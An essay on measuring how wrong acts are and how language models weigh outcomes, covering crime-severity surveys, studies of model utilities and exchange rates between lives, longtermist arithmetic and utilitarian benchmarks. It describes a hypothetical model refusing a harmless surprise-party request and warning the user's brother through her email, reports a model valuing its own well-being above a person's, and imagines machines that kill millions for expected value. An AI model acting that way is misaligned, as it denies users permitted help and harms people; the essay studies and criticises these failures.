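In the 1960s, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang tried to measure the seriousness of crimes with a method from psychophysics, the study of how strongly people sense things such as light and sound. Wolfgang and others used the method in a 1977 survey of 60,000 American adults, and the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results as *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985). Interviewers told each person to count the theft of a parked bicycle as 10 and to rate 25 offences in proportion, so an offence twice as serious would get 20. The researchers combined the answers into scores for 204 offences, scaled so that stealing one dollar scored 1.

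| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| An armed robber shoots a struggling victim dead | 43.2 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes the water supply and 20 people die | 39.1 |
| A bomb goes off in a public building and injures nobody | 24.5 |
| A child under 16 plays truant | 0.2 |

The acts are mostly ranked as one would expect, but the scores make no sense as weights. The killing in the robbery scores only about 43 times as high as stealing a dollar, so 44 such thefts would outweigh it. Two bombings that each kill one person add up to 87.8, more than the score for one bombing that kills twenty. A machine that added these scores would therefore let one bomb kill twenty people to prevent two bombs from killing one person each.

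Hardly any of the 60,000 would have agreed to that. They were rating how bad each crime was, and nobody asked them to trade one against another. They may also have been judging the criminal as much as the harm. The factory's twenty deaths scored lower than the bomber's single killing, presumably because the bomber meant to kill. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), a review of such research, notes that surveys have traditionally measured how harmful and how wrong an offence is, but have often not accounted for intent systematically.

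The Bureau concluded that people generally agree about the severity of particular crimes. Victims of crime gave higher scores than other people, and older people took large thefts more seriously than younger people did, but men's and women's scores did not differ significantly overall.

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban argue for the stronger claim that people's intuitions about how much blame wrongdoers deserve are specific and widely shared across cultures. They base this on earlier research and their own ranking experiments, and limit it to a core of physical aggression, taking things without consent (as with the stolen cookie), and deception in transactions.

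In *A Core of Agreement*, three other legal scholars, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), accept that people judge wrongdoing by largely universal mental processes, but think the resulting judgements vary significantly between cultural groups. Both views could be true if people everywhere condemn taking without consent but disagree about what belongs to whom. In *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban concede that their earlier wording was not careful enough. Braman and colleagues note in a reply that the two sides also agree that people sometimes disagree about whether conduct should be a crime at all.

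*Disagreements about Justice* (Robinson, 2013) reports two studies in which agreement broke down as cases moved away from the core and involved more culturally dependent facts. People then rely more on explicit reasoning, personal values and experience, which differ from person to person.

People may also agree on which acts are worse but disagree widely about how much worse they are. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, quote sceptics who accept that people may agree about the relative harm of crimes but argue that they vary greatly in how large they think each harm is. One judge may think that a burglary deserves six months and a rape two years, while another would give five years and thirty. Both judges rank the crimes in the same order, so a study that recorded only rankings would miss their disagreement.

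A machine that learns from people can learn a fairly clear ranking of everyday acts of theft, violence and fraud by how wrong they are. It has a much less definite target for how much worse one act is than another. But people who cannot put that difference into numbers can still reject an absurd trade-off when they see one, and a machine would need to do that too.

### A correlation of 0.95

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared people's moral ratings of several hundred short scenarios with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings lay on a straight line. Some researchers took this to suggest that models could replace people in certain psychology experiments.

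A correlation that high is easier to get than it sounds. Suppose people rate six acts at +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3. A learner that only distinguishes good acts from bad ones rates the good ones at +2 and the bad ones at −2. Its ratings correlate with people's at 0.93, although it rates a killing no worse than a stolen cookie. If another learner's ratings were all ten times people's, the correlation would be exactly 1.

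According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared average ratings from 940 people on 60 situations with predictions by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high again, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings differed clearly from people's. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

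One model gave the 60 situations only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because averages over many people nearly always differ at least slightly, and one person using the same scale might also repeat a few round numbers. But the models often gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently, as a learner would if it knew little more than whether an act is right or wrong.

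Both models are old by 2026, so these results provide little evidence about the size of current models' errors. But correlation is a weak test for any model.

### Small wrongs treated as grave

Grizzard's result also shows a tendency to overreact. A learner that judges bad acts to be worse than they are can do damage, though it may seem safer than one that excuses them. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to help her tell her brother that his birthday dinner is off, so that she can surprise him. A model that treats every lie as serious will refuse, and may lecture her about trust. If the same model managed her email, it might warn the brother.

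People can match their response to how serious a wrong is. A man who sees a colleague take a pen home can ignore it or tease her, and he would call the police only for something much worse. A developer who trains a model only on requests labelled "answer" or "refuse" gives it just two responses to choose from. Requests for a bomb recipe and for a slightly unkind joke may both be labelled "refuse", and the model can fit both labels without learning that one request is more serious than the other.

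Overrating small wrongs can also lead to terrible choices, because choosing between wrongs means comparing them. Suppose a model scores a death at 100 and a harmless lie at 10. If a man hiding refugees must tell eleven lies to save one of them, the lies total 110, so the model will advise him to tell the truth and let the refugee die, even though it may well rate killing as the worst thing anyone can do. On a scale with a fixed end, rating small wrongs closer to that end also leaves less room to show how much worse killing is.

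### How choices become exchange rates

Forced choices can reveal how far apart in value a model places two outcomes, even when it would not state this if asked directly. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

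They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. In their method, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each utility varies around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*, and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μx* − *μy*) ÷ √(*σx*² + *σy*²))

Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the square root is 1, a model that picks *x* in 84 choices out of 100 puts *x* one unit above *y*, and a model that picks *x* in 98 puts it about two units above. The distances depend on how consistently the model chooses. If it always picks *x*, that comparison sets no upper limit on the distance, and the researchers have to rely on comparisons with other outcomes that lie between the two.

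For exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good, such as the number of lives in a given country, and fitted the curve

utility of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Mazeika and colleagues could then work out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to give one Japanese life the same utility as about ten American lives. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, both well above American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

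Even with a ten-to-one exchange rate, the model may be far from certain to let nine Americans die to save one person in Japan. In an invented example, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life in 82 choices out of 100, a gap of 0.92 units. If *a* is 1 for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* to the power 0.92, or about 2.5. If *a* is 0.4, the same gap gives a rate of ten. But with *a* at 0.4, going from ten American lives to a hundred also adds only 0.92 units, so the model would choose to save a hundred Americans instead of ten in only 82 choices out of 100. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on the model's choices, or that the number of lives has very little effect. The second would also be a bad error about degree, though of a different kind.

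### The order of the options and the task at hand

The most common objection is that such choices depend on how the researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled "A". They argue that the model does this when it is indifferent but has to choose. At $10,000 it took the money in either order, and at $1,000 it took the car. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

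This is a good answer for cases like the car, and later work partly supports it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers from choices how much models would pay for things, found order bias in the larger models it tested, but swapping the options gave similar estimates. The smaller models had too much order bias to analyze. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models made substantially different choices when the options came in a different order, so a test that uses only one order may mainly measure the effect of that order.

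Rewording the question seems to matter less in some tests. Mazeika and colleagues got similar utilities after translating the questions, rephrasing them and adding unrelated software logs. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions in scenarios varied by only 2.5% across five wordings, compared with 9.3% for their answers to a values questionnaire. But *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that rewording greatly changed how three of five recent models priced the time of people in different countries. GPT-5.4 Mini valued people's time almost equally across continents with one wording, but distinguished clearly between continents with two others.

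Changing the task has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a smaller version of the utility experiment with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gave each model the same choices on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the distances between their utilities changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between settings.

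The figure of 2.47 compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, so chance would produce some difference. The typical change between two settings was smaller, about 1.55 times. Trhlik and colleagues also divide one utility by another, without fitting the curves used to estimate the ten-to-one rate, so their figures do not show how much that rate would change. Still, some changes are hard to dismiss. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was given only the question.

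A model may also change its answer because it is predicting what a Reddit user would write, without any change in what it would choose itself. Trhlik and colleagues do not settle whether this is the cause. The cause may not matter much to someone relying on the model, since a model in real use is always doing some task.

### What newer models do with their rankings

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also found orderly preferences in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The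 model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving the lives of people of a nationality it favoured, and others low.

The models did not work noticeably harder for the outcomes they preferred. Judges who did not know the outcome at stake chose the work done for the preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. The models were capable of better work, since the version written after a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful. Models may therefore respond to the kinds of causes they identify as bad, while their finer rankings of outcomes have little effect on what they do.

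The result makes it less likely that a model ranking Japanese lives above American ones is secretly working to favor Japanese lives. It is less reassuring about a model that has to decide which of two hospitals gets the last ventilators, because that decision is a choice between outcomes, much like the questions that produced the rankings. The quality of an essay is a poor guide to how the model would choose.

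For language models, the fifth step looks largely wrong about the order of common wrongs, but better supported about the distances between them. The evidence about distances comes mostly from small, mid-sized or older models, so it may not hold for the strongest ones. Greater ability does not obviously solve the problem, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its task of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, and the smallest model was the least sensitive.

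Even a stable and fair exchange rate would capture only part of how wrong an act is. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world a model would prefer, not what anyone may do to bring it about. A nurse may hope that five strangers survive a crash rather than one, yet refuse to kill the one to save the five. She refuses because she thinks killing him would wrong him in a way that a count of survivors leaves out, not because she thinks his life is worth more than theirs.

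## Utilitarian reasoning and extreme long-term trade-offs

A nurse who refuses to kill one person to save five chooses the outcome with fewer survivors. Under utilitarianism, which counts only total well-being, it seems she should kill. Many utilitarians would say she should refuse, because patients would avoid hospitals where nurses did this. The sixth step of the argument is that a machine would accept monstrous trade-offs that a person brought up among people rejects. The usual examples, such as killing everyone to cure cancer, involve a machine that pursues a single total without limit. People sometimes reason the same way, so it is possible to check whether the fault lies in the reasoning or in the lack of a human upbringing.

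### One quantity to maximise

Most machine learning works by making some number as high or as low as possible. A designer who wants such a system to behave morally needs a number for it to maximise, and utilitarianism provides one. In a 2015 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the theory "almost computer-readable", but added that it leads to paradoxes in edge cases and that a machine would need a weight for everything in the world.

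Moral rules are harder to program than an instruction to minimize total harm. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) points out that rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. If everything a machine could do, including nothing, harms somebody, a rule against ever harming anyone leaves it no permitted option, but a machine that adds up harms can always pick the option with the smallest total.

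Public bodies already make some decisions by adding up benefits. Britain's National Health Service values each year of life a treatment adds according to its quality. Suppose one treatment gives ten patients two more years each at 0.8 of full health, and another gives one patient 12 years in full health. The totals are 16 and 12, so a hospital that could afford only one would choose the first. This is a sensible way to compare treatments, but nobody at the hospital would use it to decide whether to kill a patient for his organs.

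### Ending suffering and maximising pleasure

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. If morality requires only minimizing suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it.

Smart was criticising the philosopher Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Popper also had principles in favour of tolerance and against tyranny, which might forbid the ruler to act. Smart replied that anyone who took the aim of reducing suffering seriously should override those principles here. He argued that people resist even a benevolent tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but no one would be left to suffer after the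 weapon was used. Alexander's imaginary cancer machine treats the rule against killing in much the same way. In both cases the rule exists only to serve a goal, so it is set aside when breaking it serves the goal better.

Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism handles the case better because it also counts the happiness the ruler would destroy. If a person's remaining life would contain 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, killing her painlessly prevents the suffering but also destroys the happiness, for a net loss of 20. But this reasoning protects her only if her remaining life would contain more happiness than suffering and no happier being could take her place.

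Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" of unlimited power that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, exactly and throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it turns all available matter into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If only human pleasure counts, it can leave people alive and alter their brains. The neuroscience they cite suggests that particular brain regions add pleasure to a sensation, so a machine could make people feel the greatest possible pleasure while they lie motionless on the ground. Telling it to satisfy people's desires would not help much, because desires conflict and it would be easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie there than to build a world that gave everybody what they want now. If told to minimise suffering, the machine would painlessly kill everyone, as Smart's ruler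 does.

Some of these disasters happen because the genie takes instructions literally. If a designer wrote "pleasure" but meant a good life, a machine that interprets language better could correct the mistake, and current language models are much less literal than the genie. But if the designer sincerely believed that only pleasure matters, the machine interpreted him correctly. If the motionless people horrify him, he has to decide whether to give up his theory or ignore his horror.

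### A million killings for a hundred million expected lives

The long-term version needs no exotic technology, only large numbers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people. If each lives for about a century, that makes

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

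Bostrom then considers cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁸ lives, which he describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom compares the reduction in risk with saving lives, and does not suggest killing anyone. But suppose a machine maximised only expected lives, and could get the reduction only by killing a million people. It would kill them, because it would count a million lives lost and a hundred million gained. It would do the same for any reduction larger than 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundredth of the reduction Bostrom considers.

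Bostrom also gives a far larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, for a civilisation of computer-based minds spread through space. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰. The published number is too small by a factor of ten billion, yet the conclusion is the same either way. This is worrying because a machine that reasoned this way could make an enormous mistake and have no reason to look for it.

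Bostrom calls the priority of preventing extinction a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends. To justify the killings from his comparison, a machine would have to drop those other ends, count possible future lives equally with present ones, accept no limits on what it may do to people, and trust calculations about tiny probabilities.

### Whether possible lives count equally

Economists often give benefits less weight the later they arrive. If the machine discounted well-being by 1% a year, all future years together would count for about as much as 100 present ones. Bostrom's population of a billion amounts to ten million lives a year, so the whole future would count as 10⁹ lives. The cut in risk would then be worth ten lives, and the machine would not kill a million people for it. Even a discount of 0.00001% a year would reduce the gain to a million lives, the same as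 the number killed.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the strong form, in which these effects matter most in today's most important decisions. They agree that their position could not survive even a modest discount on future well-being, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later, as did 38% of the economists in a survey of experts on discounting. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would count as much as more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, and living later seems no reason for those people to count for so much less.

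A better objection is that most of the 10¹⁶ people may never exist. If humanity dies out, nobody is worse off for not having been born. On this "person-affecting" view, the cut in risk matters only for people who would exist anyway. Among the eight billion alive now, it saves at most 80 lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting this view, but point out that a badly designed superintelligent AI could make the future worse without causing extinction. A large population would then exist either way, and most person-affecting views allow that it is better for that population to live well. So even if the objection rules out the calculation about extinction, a similar one about bad futures may still hold.

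The number of lives is also open to doubt. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's calculation at the start of a series that aims to show how people have inflated such estimates. One possible source of inflation is the assumption that humanity will survive for the whole billion years once it gets past the present danger. If every later century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about 100 more centuries.

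| Assumption about the future | Lives counted | Value of cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years, all counted equally | 10¹⁶ | 100,000,000 lives |
| A 1% risk of extinction in every century | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| A discount of 1% a year | 10⁹ | 10 lives |

Bostrom expects the risk of extinction to fall, rather than stay steady, once people have built self-supporting colonies in space, because a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everybody. If he is right, the larger figure is closer to the truth. But the value of the killings then depends on a forecast about space colonies, and changing that forecast can alter the value by a factor of 100,000.

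### Limits on what anyone may do to people

Most people would say, without needing to check these sums, that a million people have a right not to die for somebody else's project, however valuable it is. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, because it restricts what one may do to people even for a better overall result.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose what is nearly best for the far future when the stakes are very high and no serious side constraint applies, as when someone chooses a career or a charity. They ask whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the later world freer and more democratic, and answer no, partly because a constraint as serious as the one against killing may be absolute or close to it. Strong longtermism as they defend it therefore does not imply that the million killings are justified.

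Utilitarians reply that absolute constraints lead to absurd results. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and hardly anybody agrees. If a minor constraint should give way to save one life, perhaps a major one should give way to save a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill accept that minor constraints give way when enough is at stake, but allow that some constraints, such as a ban on torture, might never do so.

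Whether the constraint holds in a machine depends largely on how its designers build it in. Suppose the machine counts each killing as a thousand times worse than an ordinary death. A million killings then count as 10⁹ deaths, more than the 10⁸ expected lives, so the machine refuses. But it would kill for any cut in risk larger than 10⁻⁷, and with Bostrom's larger estimate of the future, it would kill for almost any cut, however small. A heavier weight only increases the cut in risk needed to justify the killings. For the constraint to hold whatever the stakes, it would have to remove the killings from the options before the machine adds anything up. This is difficult too, since almost every action carries some risk of killing someone, and a machine that refused all such risks could not, for example, drive an ambulance.

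In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) argues that longtermism conflicts with a plausible scepticism about aggregation, the practice of summing benefits to different people. Each possible future person gains one chance in a hundred million, while each of the million victims loses her life for certain. On a sceptical view, no number of such tiny gains can outweigh a loss like hers. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this scepticism would also rule out some plausible duties. A Briton who joined the fight in the Second World War gave any particular person only a tiny expected benefit, but may still have had a duty to join. Their examples do not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, as they concede, and are even less like killing them.

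### Trusting tiny probabilities

Suppose that someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to prefer gambles like this however small the chance, provided the prize is large enough. Harris's *Summary*, which outlines a defence of fanaticism, describes a choice between giving £1,500 to a mosquito-net charity, where it will probably save a life, and giving it to a brain-simulation project that is probably physically impossible.

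The oldest well-known case is Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God even if they think his existence very unlikely, because the possible reward is so great. As Alexander points out, most people are unmoved by this argument even if they cannot find the flaw in it, while a machine that maximises expected value has no such resistance unless somebody builds it in. Anyone could then control the machine by threatening it with an enormous punishment, even if it judged the threat almost certainly empty, because a large enough punishment would outweigh the low probability of its being carried out.

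Ignoring very small probabilities is an obvious remedy, but it has surprising consequences. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that begins with the option of saving a thousand people for certain. It then offers a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of success by one per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of people saved by ten. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anybody is one in a trillion. Anyone who would reject the final gamble in favour of the original option must refuse at least one trade, and so must turn down the chance to save ten times as many people because of a barely noticeable drop in probability.

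*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises further problems for non-fanatical rankings. One is that such a ranking can depend on remote events that the choice does not affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. This happens, for example, if each extra good life adds slightly less value than the one before and total value has a ceiling. The value of saving people today then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so a doctor judging that value would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, also by Wilkinson, defends a version of this argument against later objections.

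Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. But they suspect that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, and they doubt that the relevant probabilities are that small. They think a billion dollars of careful spending could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to guard against it isn't usually considered fanatical. They admit that the case is less clear for a donor who gives $10,000, which might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

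We can reject the million killings without solving any of this, because the machine has no good way of knowing that they would help. Bostrom himself warns that the chance of a hidden flaw in an analysis can be much larger than the small probability it was meant to estimate. Suppose the machine calculates that the massacre would cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, but there is a 1% chance that it has reasoned badly and the massacre would instead raise the risk by 10⁻⁶, perhaps by starting a war. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, which cancels the whole benefit even without counting the million deaths. A maximiser could in principle have evidence good enough to overcome this, but it is hard to imagine what that evidence would be.

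### Well-raised people and distant goals

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, and other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. These philosophers presumably had ordinary upbringings. They reached their views by argument, and some of them probably disliked where the argument led. An AI could follow the same arguments even if it had something like a human upbringing.

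Singer (2021), himself a utilitarian, warned in *The Hinge of History* that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make present problems seem almost insignificant and seem to justify almost anything. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin used the goal of communism to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis killed for a "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not accuse any present longtermist of countenancing atrocities, but pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name either. Singer recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now, such as educating them and helping them escape poverty.

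A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that, by the same reasoning, the young Singer should have kept quiet about farm animals, because the suffering of billions of animals could also be used to excuse violence. This is a fair defence of caring about large numbers. Another commenter pointed out that people who accept firm moral constraints reject atrocities on principle, while utilitarians reject them only because of their expected results. Singer's warning therefore matters most for people or machines without such constraints.

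Socialised people can clearly accept monstrous trade-offs too, since the officials who ran these regimes had parents and teachers. Upbringing may still affect whether someone who reaches such a conclusion acts on it. When Greaves and MacAskill consider the guillotine, they start from the view that mass executions are wrong and ask what else must then be true. To do the same, a machine would have to treat the wrongness of the act as evidence against the argument. If it treated people's horror merely as a fact about people, it would have no reason to re-examine the argument.

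### Whether common sense is what errs

Utilitarians can reply that the argument may be right and the horror mistaken. Moral common sense developed among people who dealt with families and villages, and it responds poorly to large numbers. For example, hardly anyone feels a thousand times worse about a million deaths than about a thousand.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believes most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the wars is far greater, because only the second also prevents all the centuries of human life that might have followed. Parfit's argument is good, and a machine with ordinary human reactions might make the same mistake as most people.

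But insensitivity to numbers can explain only some of the verdicts that utilitarians want to correct. It might explain why people give too little to prevent a pandemic. The nurse who will not kill one patient to save five, however, understands that more people will die if she refuses, so her refusal needs another explanation.

The philosopher R. M. Hare's reply lets utilitarians keep most of common sense by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people should follow firm principles such as "don't kill", and feel bad about breaking them, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes and find excuses. Critical thinking, which is utilitarian, is for choosing those principles and settling conflicts between them. On this account, a utilitarian can explain why the nurse is right to refuse without calculating.

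The same reasoning supports giving a machine a firm rule against killing for the greater good. Suppose the machine sometimes concludes that killing a million people would save a hundred million. When it is right, the killings save a net 99 million lives, and when it is wrong, they lose a million. If fewer than one in a hundred of these conclusions are correct, a machine that always refuses will do better than one that acts on them.

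Hare's solution has weaknesses, though. The problem with tiny probabilities also affects the choice of rule. If the machine calculates that 10²⁰ lives are at stake, its conclusion has to be right only about once in a hundred trillion cases for acting to have the higher expected value. The machine might also engage in critical thinking at the wrong moment and decide that this case is the exception. A good upbringing gives people some protection against this because it makes killing hard to do even for someone who has convinced himself that he should. A machine that follows the rule only because it has calculated that doing so produces better outcomes has no such protection.

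### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective in the strict mathematical sense. He starts from work in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others, which shows that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy several principles at once that nearly everyone finds compelling.

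A simplified version uses four imaginary worlds, where higher numbers mean better lives and numbers from one to three mean lives barely worth living.

1. A million people all live at level 100.
2. The same million live at 101, and a vast number of additional people live at 1.
3. Everyone in that larger population lives at 2.
4. Everyone in it lives at 3.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, since the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. If there are enough newcomers, world 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because everyone is equally well off and nearly everybody gains. World 4 is clearly better than world 3, so it must also be better than world 1. But most people think that a million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would make world 1 at least as good as world 4 and the rankings circular.

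A machine that gives each world a single score cannot reproduce this circle, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley argues that learning the scores from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's answers contain the same conflict. Some philosophers would give up one principle and accept, for instance, the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into machines while people disagree about it so deeply.

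He would rather the machine leave some comparisons undecided, and he proves that at least two in the circle must stay that way. If the machine ranks each of worlds 2 to 4 at least as high as the one before, it follows that 4 is at least as good as 1, so that comparison can't be the only undecided one. Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one world is better than another.

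This is a good argument against handing a powerful machine one final formula, but it does less to prevent the million killings. A machine with an incomplete ranking still has to do something when the ranking doesn't settle which option is better, and its designers have to specify what, perhaps waiting and asking people. The version with probabilities needs particular care because the enormous totals can decide the matter again. This can happen if the machine is 99% sure that killing for future lives is wrong and 1% sure that only totals matter, and multiplies those probabilities by the size of the stakes. Uncertainty about values is useful only if it makes the machine more cautious, and calculating expected value does not guarantee that by itself.

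### How language models answer dilemmas

The machines in these arguments maximise a total by stipulation. Developers train language models on text in which people disagree about such trade-offs, so finding out which way the models lean requires measurement.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking. "Impartial beneficence" is the belief that people should do as much good as they can for everyone, even at a cost to themselves. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good, for example by accepting that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more people overall. Answers run from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The researchers asked each question in six ways, including some with the scale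 reversed, and discarded results that varied too much.

In an earlier study, ordinary people averaged 3.31 on instrumental harm. Of the eleven models whose answers were consistent enough to compare, nine scored significantly lower, including GPT-4 at 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.53, and only one, a small model, scored significantly higher. On impartial beneficence, people averaged 3.65 and ten of 14 models scored higher. The larger models were closer to the human average, and two of them, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored below it. Most of these models therefore endorsed generosity to strangers but rejected sacrificing anyone for it, which is nearly the opposite of what the sixth step predicts.

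All of these models are now old. Safety training may also have affected their answers, since it could make a model automatically reject any statement that approves of killing. Partly to address this, the researchers repeated the test on nine of the models with 90 new statements and got similar results. But a model trained to reject such statements in general could still answer all of them the same way.

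Models can judge moral dilemmas differently after discussing them with one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, a standard set of dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of itself. All six rated harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, as more acceptable in groups, though for GPT-4.1 the difference was clear only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect.

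Taking the models together, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 in the dilemmas about direct harm. If a model on its own had a 30% chance of rating a killing at 5 or above, that shift would raise the chance to about 44%. Human groups move in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people pay more attention to the consequences. In the models, the change seemed to come from weaker attention to moral norms or from greater impartiality between strangers and friends. A developer who tested only one copy of a model would miss this effect in systems where several copies work together.

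A model can lean towards utilitarian answers without consistently maximising anything. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for contradictions in models' moral answers. In one example about library funding, a model's answers include praise for a decision because it gives people equal access to the internet and educational resources, a suggestion that favouring the busiest branches might be justifiable because more people would benefit, and a claim that looking after every branch would be fairer. A person thinking aloud might say all of this, but a machine that maximised one total would have to choose between these approaches.

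None of these experiments tests whether a model would accept the certain deaths of many people in exchange for a slightly safer future. A good test would change one assumption at a time. It could ask whether a model would kill a million people to save a hundred million who are alive now, then to save a hundred million who will live in a thousand years, and then for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ people. A model that only maximised expected lives saved would accept all three trades. A model that refused the first would probably have something like a side constraint, while one that accepted the first two and refused the last would be discounting tiny probabilities.

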